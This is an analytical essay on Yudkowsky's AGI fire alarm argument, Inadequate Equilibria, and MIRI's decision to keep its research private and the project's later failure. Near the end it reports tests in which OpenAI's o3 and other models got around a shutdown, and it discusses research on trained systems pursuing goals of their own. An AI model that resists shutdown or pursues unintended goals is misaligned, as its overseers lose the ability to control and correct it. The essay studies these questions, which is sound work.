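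Last, he thought that most confident forecasts had no model behind them. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what "it" means in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The best programs got 50% to 60% right, and this panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in that time.

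He also cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about every task gave the same chance within 44 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so Yudkowsky concluded that the respondents were producing numbers they had no way to estimate.

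A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a difference that Yudkowsky had omitted. The first group had already estimated when four particular occupations would be automated, and then when one they expected to be automated especially late would be. Someone who has just put one job eighty years away can't consistently say that all jobs will be automated sooner. The order of the questions may therefore explain much of the gap. But forecasts that move by decades with the wording or order of the questions are still a poor reason to wait. The gap also persisted in the 2023 edition of the survey, where the two answers were 2116 and 2047.

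### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky also doubted that a clear warning would help. His "law of continued failure", which Coral applies to Mr. Topaz's company, holds that an institution failing badly and obviously will not become competent after the next shock. His example is a country that uses nine-digit numbers as the passwords to people's bank accounts. A country that would set up such a system is not competent enough to respond well when thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers.

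He thought individuals behaved similarly. In MIRI's early years, people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He advised anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months coming up with the best scheme for it they could, and to publish it even if it was bad. Some people felt too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years. He suggested they imagine that everyone else gave the same odds and thought it right to act. If acting then felt much easier, he argued, their hesitation had little to do with uncertainty about when AGI would arrive.

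The law is plausible as a default, but *Inadequate Equilibria* includes a case of recovery. Infections from central lines, tubes that hospitals place in large veins, once killed about 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist that included hand-washing could prevent at least half of the infections. Hospitals neglected such precautions for years, then partly adopted them, and infections fell by 43%. This is consistent with the law, which only rules out sudden competence, but it shows that a failing system can improve gradually. The law is therefore a much stronger reason for alarm about AI if there will be little time to learn from mistakes.

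### Constantin, the die and Grace

Sarah Constantin, who thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, agreed that people could already do useful safety work. But she objected to his suggestion that a leading project might be far ahead of what outsiders could see. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she would not have expected if secret research were far ahead of published research. Her reasons for thinking AGI was distant were that progress came mostly from more computing power, systems were bad at applying what they learned from one problem to another, and intelligence probably needed something more like concepts than pattern recognition.

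Constantin gave no date for AGI, but she was confident that it would not arrive within five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017. That prediction will be hard to judge even after the ten years are up, because today's language models depend on both the transformer, a design Google researchers published in June 2017, and later training methods. She was right that computing power was important, but it took the field much further than she suggested it would.

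Another commenter explained why forecasts might stay the same until the end. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. The forecast is sound each time, but the fact that it never gets shorter doesn't show that success is far off. The example assumes that the roller learns nothing from one roll about the next, whereas forecasters do learn something from AI research.

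Katja Grace (2021), who had led the 2017 survey, gave the fullest criticism in *Beyond fire alarms*. She argued that fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She suspects alarms mostly help by waking people or alerting those who can't see the fire. In schools and dormitories, they also work because somebody in authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave.

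She also quotes what Latané and Darley's subjects said afterwards. Those who stayed said they had decided the smoke was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or even a "truth gas", and did not admit to hiding their fear. Latané and Darley thought that other people's calm changed how the students interpreted the smoke. If so, better evidence about AI might persuade people even without common knowledge. But people who are embarrassed may also talk themselves out of being afraid, so the interviews are not conclusive.

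Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger in stages. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, somebody goes to look, and each step makes the next less awkward. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew this way, with no single event that everyone accepted as an alarm. A commenter replied that there was little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrived, and gave the response to COVID-19 as a counterexample. The ozone case is a fair answer, since several countries restricted the responsible chemicals in the 1970s, before anyone had found the hole over Antarctica.

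Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms, agreeing on a trigger and a response while nobody is frightened. Since 2023, several AI companies have tried something similar by publishing policies that name capabilities that would require extra safeguards. But each company judges its own results, and nobody else gains permission to act when one company decides that a trigger has been met.

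### How the prediction has fared

The panellist knew the field well enough to make a correct two-year forecast about the Winograd schemas, but the same forecast for three years would have failed. The two years ended around the start of 2019. That February, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71%, and another model reached about 90% before the end of the year.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about how people would behave. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles against worrying about catastrophe until the end, and any general panic to be about fairly trivial dangers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton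 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, continued to dismiss such fears, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but by then a researcher could voice them without seeming foolish, which is the kind of gradual change Grace had described.

He also wrote that by the time an AI seemed smart in conversation, it would already be an AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart to many people in late 2022, but few experts called it an AGI. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, some people thought ChatGPT's release had some characteristics of a fire alarm, because AI safety received much more attention afterward.

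Yudkowsky's central claim, that no sign would bring agreement about when AGI was coming, has held up. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The thirteen-year gap exaggerates their disagreement because the milestones differ, but they also disagreed about more similar milestones. The update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's figure is still twice the probability that Fermi gave the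 chain reaction.

Other parts of the essay are too vague to test. Yudkowsky allowed that it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten years off "very soon before the end", which nobody can check until AGI arrives. And if an alarm has to convince everyone, almost no danger has ever had one, including climate change. By that standard, the prediction that AGI would have no fire alarm was very likely to come true whatever happened with AI.

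### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

If experts can be this wrong, an outsider needs a way to tell when to trust them. *Inadequate Equilibria*, which Yudkowsky published in November 2017, tries to find one by examining incentives. It distinguishes three properties that people often confuse.

A market price is efficient relative to someone who can't predict its average change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying the same. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so a trader can't expect to profit, even though the price may move a lot.

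A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its mistakes, even obvious ones. In the book's invented town of Boomville, 20,000 people who believe house prices can only rise are bidding for 10,000 houses. Another 10,000 investors can see that prices will fall, but they can't borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later for less, as they could with shares. So the houses stay overpriced. Underpriced houses are rare, though, because any of those investors could buy one.

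A system is adequate if it takes the opportunities people care about at some stated rate, such as saving 10,000 lives for $100,000. In Yudkowsky's simplified model of science, researchers want citations and funders want prestige, so a cheap project that would save many lives but bring neither will not happen. A single researcher who cares only about saving lives can't fix this, because no funder will pay, and a single generous funder may find no qualified researcher. Nobody has money or time to spare for a better idea, because everyone is already competing as hard as they can for citations or prestige.

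The book traces such failures to three causes:

- The people who make a decision don't benefit from making it well.
- The people who decide can't get reliable information from those who have it.
- Everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing alone. Buyers stay on an inferior website because the sellers are there, and sellers stay because of the buyers.

### Infant nutrition and the Bank of Japan

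Some newborns can't digest enough food and must be fed through a vein. From 1961, the fat in this feed came from soybean oil, and many babies on it developed liver disease. *Inadequate Equilibria* quotes a trial in which 4 of 42 babies switched to fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 who stayed on soybean oil. For years it was illegal to sell the fish-oil version across state lines in the United States.

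All three causes play a part in Yudkowsky's account. Scientists win little fame by running a large study to confirm someone else's finding. Parents and voters can't tell this warning from the many others competing for their attention. And researchers can't ignore the journals that prefer new discoveries, because universities hire people who publish in them.

Later research mostly supports the medical claim. In *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates*, Guthrie and Burrin (2021) judged that the type of fat contributes to the disease and that mixtures with fish oil show promise for preventing it. In *Exclusive Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Rescue Strategy Improves Cholestasis in Neonates*, Ramiro-Cortijo, Del Pozo Arribas and colleagues (2023) note that the disease has resolved in infants given feeds made wholly or partly from fish oil.

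But the trial's figures, 10% against 37%, probably overstate the oil's effect, because the doctors did not assign babies to the two groups at random. According to *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effect of Combination of Pure Fish Oil* (2019), patients on pure fish oil also received less fat overall, which may explain part of the benefit. In another gradual recovery, though a very late one, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product Omegaven for children with this liver disease in July 2018, eight months after the book came out.

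The Bank of Japan is the book's main example of an outsider judging experts correctly. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky recalls saying that the bank was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. He was not an economist, but he trusted bloggers such as Scott Sumner, whom he had seen make correct predictions. Only the bank controlled the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Investors had seen the mistake and already accounted for it in share prices, so nobody could profit by correcting it. The bank set out to double the money supply in 2013, under a new governor. Yudkowsky wrote that real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%.

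Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and the trend did not clearly change afterwards. Inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target until 2022, apart from a brief jump in 2014 that Barnett attributes to a sales tax.

One defence is that the bank never really carried out the policy Yudkowsky wanted, since inflation hardly rose. Barnett replied that if the old policy was costing trillions, even a partial correction should have had a large effect.

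In its own review, the bank estimated that the easing raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024), which gives a rough measure of that effect. In an economy of about $5 trillion, that is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, and the gains would take eleven to fifteen years to reach even $1 trillion. *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024) reported that the review also found the easing had failed to anchor inflation at 2% and had distorted the bond market.

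Yudkowsky was probably right that more money would help, and share prices rose as soon as investors learned of the change. But he got the earlier trend wrong, and the evidence doesn't show a loss of trillions. A bolder policy might have done more, but nobody has tested that.

### The dispute over modesty

The book also criticizes epistemic modesty. Bayesian Investor's 2017 review, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria*, loosely defines this as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. The main argument for modesty is symmetry. If two people disagree, each can conclude that the other reasons badly, so neither can tell from the disagreement alone who is right. The software developer Hal Finney went as far as adopting the majority view on most questions by default.

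Yudkowsky replies that people can look beyond the disagreement itself and ask who gains from being right and whether anyone can correct a mistake. He would not bet against the price of Microsoft shares, because thousands of well-paid specialists can profit by correcting it, but nobody outside the Bank of Japan could correct the bank's mistakes. He also gives the example of AI alignment, which hardly any academics worked on before 2015. A modest observer might have inferred that there was no useful work to do. An observer who looked at incentives would not have inferred this, and the field's later growth suggests that the second observer would have been wiser.

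Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, published a defence of modesty in late October 2017, as the first chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria* were appearing online. He argued that in most cases people should give almost no weight to the view they find most convincing, and instead defer to an idealised consensus of experts. In his view, they can still share their impressions as evidence for others, but shouldn't give an impression extra weight because it is their own.

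In the book's later chapters, Yudkowsky attributes much of modesty's appeal to fear of trying and failing, and to resentment of people who claim more status than others think they have earned. This may describe some modest people, but it doesn't answer Lewis's argument, which would be just as strong if nobody felt either emotion. Yudkowsky's point about incentives is a better answer, although Lewis could accept much of it by giving less weight to experts who have little incentive to be right.

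The Bank of Japan case doesn't show which of them is right. As Yudkowsky admits, Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too, so a modest person who counted the views of all the economists might have agreed with him. He also concedes that governments mostly try the proposals with the most mainstream support, so his successes there are little evidence for his more unusual views.

Reviewers liked the book's account of institutions. Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, ranked the book among the best things Yudkowsky had written and singled out its insights into how bureaucracies fail. Scott Alexander compared it to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God allows evil, with the market in God's place.

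Yudkowsky warned readers against always trusting themselves over experts. It is easy to invent a story about why any institution is broken, he argued, and people who do so often fail because they overlook how hard everyone else is already competing. Even a correct story only shows that the experts might be wrong, and the outsider still needs some evidence of being right. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky admits to having endorsed a mistaken theory of obesity and to losing money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected.

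## MIRI's decision to keep its research private, and what came of it

By the end of 2017, the speed of AI progress had changed MIRI's plans. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) referred readers to the fire alarm essay for its new outlook and said it would explore several new lines of research, partly by writing software. It wanted to add about ten research staff, mostly engineers, within two years, and warned donors that most experiments fail.

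In November 2018 MIRI published a fuller account, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Nate Soares (2018) signed the update and supplied many of its ideas, but other staff wrote parts of it. The update credited the new research to ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of this research about three years earlier. The update announced that MIRI would now keep most of its results private.

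### What MIRI was trying to build

Engineers train modern neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures how wrong the network's answers are, changes each of the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished network may work very well, but nobody designed its inner workings, and they are hard to understand.

Soares feared that such a network could end up with goals its makers never chose. Similarly, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans came to want things that were only correlated with doing so, and now use birth control. MIRI therefore looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely useful but produce systems people could understand and direct. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to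 test some of the deeper alignment problems in software.

MIRI disclosed little about this research. Soares said the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. The programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language that checks whether the parts of a program fit together before running it.

When MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2018) shared the update on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, one commenter doubted that a replacement could be much more transparent. The commenter argued that any program that recognises cats has to be complicated, whatever method produces it, but thought it might help to build the program from reusable pieces, each small enough for a person to understand. MIRI may have had a better answer among the details it was withholding.

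### Deconfusion and the rocket

Soares described the purpose of all this work as deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. As a child he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor later defined two collections as equally large if their members can be paired off. Students less clever than Cantor can now use his definition to see that adding eight members to an endless list leaves its size unchanged, and that subtracting infinity from infinity has no definite answer.

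Soares thought there were similar confusions about AI. A chess program seems safe partly because it reasons only about a chessboard, not the world. But a hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits does reason about the world, despite having a very inaccurate picture of it. Soares could not say precisely how the two differed, and took this as a sign that nobody could yet state the alignment problem properly.

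Yudkowsky made the case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue. Alfonso has heard people speculate that "spaceplanes" might attack cities or become possessed by evil spirits. Beth worries instead that nobody knows where to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon. Their world has neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics, and Alfonso supposes that a pilot could aim at the Moon and steer. Beth's colleagues are working out how to fire a cannonball from a perfectly round, airless planet so that it circles forever. No such planet exists, but people who can't solve this simple case don't understand how a rocket moves either. MIRI's problems about agents with unlimited computing power were meant to be simple cases of the same kind.

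Soares had already answered a common question about the comparison, which was what goes wrong when a rocket's makers lack calculus. The problem arises during design, because the designers have no way to work out where the rocket will go, rather than in flight, because the pilot adds up the forces too slowly.

The dialogue explains well why someone might study unrealistic problems, but it is weak evidence that MIRI had chosen the right ones. Readers already know that Newton's theory exists and that it gets rockets to the Moon, while MIRI's critics doubted that alignment has a theory like this to find. Engineers have also built useful machines, such as steam engines, before they understood them. That worked because they could survive their failures, and Yudkowsky did not expect people to survive a failed attempt to align a very powerful AI.

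### The rule and the reasons for it

MIRI called its new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares said MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares's first reason was speed. He thought that AGI would probably cause a catastrophe if it arrived before people understood alignment, and that explaining their work to outsiders took researchers' time away from making progress on alignment.

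He also thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, but most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Few machine learning researchers had any use even for MIRI's finished results, such as logical induction, a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

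MIRI also meant secrecy to help its researchers think. They knew that an idea about alignment might help someone build more powerful AI, and many shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing. These researchers already worried about disclosure, and MIRI gave no measure of what they produced. But the effect is believable, and a LessWrong commenter who compared the problem to biosecurity recognised it.

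Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger of helping AI capabilities. The first is interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. A computer that keeps three decimal places might store the square root of 2 as 1.414, and squaring that gives about 1.9994 instead of 2. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound, 1.414 and 1.415, and squaring both gives a range from about 1.9994 to 2.0022, which is certain to contain 2. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should share them as widely as possible.

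The second example is probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning, in a way nobody working on it centuries ago could have foreseen. If a theory of alignment also turned out to help people build AI, publishing it might speed up the AI that MIRI feared. Soares did not know which kind of discovery MIRI would make, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

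These reasons are less consistent with each other than the update suggests. If AGI was close, MIRI had to hurry, but Soares granted that its ideas would then have little time to affect AI capabilities. If AGI was far off, publishing was more dangerous, but there was also more time to explain ideas and get them checked. Soares was reasonably unwilling to rely on either case, but the policy was a hedge, and its value depended on how much MIRI would lose by working without outside critics.

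### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares listed the drawbacks of keeping the research private. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would do less to speed up other people's work and would get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the research deserved support, and secrecy would bring social and practical burdens. He hoped to offset some of the harm to recruitment, and he was not very worried about the effect on other people's progress. He expected the remaining drawbacks to affect MIRI in full.

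Readers on LessWrong added two more. One pointed out that the people who would eventually solve the problem might still be students, who needed to learn from MIRI's current work. Another, planning a dissertation on related questions, feared spending years on something MIRI had already worked out in private.

Recruitment and funding held up better than Soares had feared. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff, with a ninth about to start, close to its target of ten. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, more than two thirds of the support it reported for the year. The loss of feedback may have mattered most, but it is much harder to measure.

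### From steady progress to "largely failed"

In its review of 2018, MIRI (2019) called progress on the new research steady and significant but much slower than it wanted, partly because writing software is slow. The review also graded MIRI's public work on its older mathematical problems. Scott Garrabrant, who led that work, had predicted how much progress it would make in five areas. The published results fell short in three and matched the prediction in two. More of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the grades are a poor measure of MIRI's work as a whole.

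In MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal, Soares again reported "steady progress". He said he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would find, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed by how long the groundwork was taking. He still thought such results would come reasonably soon.

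A year later he gave up on the main project. MIRI's December 2020 update (MIRI, 2020) quoted him as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might come. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, after about $6 million in 2019 and $3.75 million in 2018. The three-year total of roughly $17 million covered all of MIRI's work.

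Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the theory was wrong. Secrecy could have contributed to bad execution or a wrong theory, since outside engineers might have noticed mistakes in the work and outside theorists might have found a flaw in the idea. If the subject was too hard, openness would have made little difference. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to see the code, the theory and the failed attempts, which MIRI has kept private.

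MIRI's public research offers a partial comparison. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by MIRI intern Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three outside collaborators, analysed how training could produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, which was also the point of Soares's example about evolution. MIRI was delighted with the discussion and research that followed. This is evidence that other people could contribute to MIRI's questions when they could read about them, but not that they could have saved the private project, which was much more ambitious.

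### How to judge research that nobody can read

The policy made it hard for donors to judge MIRI's work. One reviewer, who compared AI safety organisations for donors every year, accepted that some research might have to be secret and did not want to push MIRI into publishing something dangerous to earn a donation. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had important secrets. The reviewer suggested that large donors could inspect the work and vouch for it to everyone else, but could not tell whether MIRI had arranged this.

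In 2019, the reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's admission that progress had been slower than expected, reasoning that such statements mostly reflect how optimistic an organisation likes to sound. The admission turned out to be an important warning. Because the research was private, the reviewer had to guess from MIRI's tone how it was going.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, criticised the secrecy among MIRI's own researchers in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), which also discusses the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely linked nonprofit. Taylor recalled that researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force somebody to reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to tell an executive about their projects, and the executive could put people with similar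 interests in touch. Taylor later wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and doubted that its private research was as good as its earlier public work, but acknowledged that disillusionment might have influenced this judgement.

Taylor left before the 2018 announcement and could not see most of the private research, so the verdict on its quality is partly a guess. The account of the rule against asking questions is more damaging. Soares had defended secrecy as a way to let colleagues share ideas freely and worry about the public later. A rule that stops colleagues from talking removes much of that benefit.

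Defenders of such rules replied that armies and intelligence agencies also tell people only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people sometimes let secrets slip. This limits the damage from a leak, but an army usually knows which information it is protecting and who needs it. MIRI was looking for connections between ideas that nobody had made yet, and an executive could introduce two researchers only after noticing that their ideas were related. Soares also replied to Taylor's post. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting events as Taylor remembered them, but he felt misunderstood on some points. He did not discuss the secrecy rules.

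The project's failure led to a further complaint. According to *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some research areas, what failed or why. Other researchers may therefore repeat its mistakes. MIRI could reply that a failed approach to alignment might still contain ideas that make AI more powerful, and that some of its staff had not given up on the theory. But AI has since advanced mainly through gradient descent, which MIRI hoped to replace. Soares himself thought publishing would be less dangerous in a situation close to this one, so the argument for continued secrecy is weaker than it was in 2018.

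### After 2020

MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the main project. The update also mentioned that Soares had solved the original version of a problem about how an agent can trust its successors, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". That paper does not seem to have come out either. MIRI continued to publish some of its other research, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world. Two engineers who joined during these years, Jeremy Schlatter and Ben Weinstein-Raun, later helped run the tests in which OpenAI's o3 and other models got around a shutdown.

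Soares and Yudkowsky found no other research plan that they thought promising enough to lead. They spent much of 2021 and 2022 explaining to other researchers why they expected the existing plans to fail. In 2023, the public reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's warnings surprised MIRI, which had not expected policymakers to take the risk of extinction so seriously. Malo Bourgon became chief executive that October, and Soares became president.

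In January 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. One colleague disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

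Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to general readers in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that countries should agree to stop its development. MIRI still holds this position in 2026.
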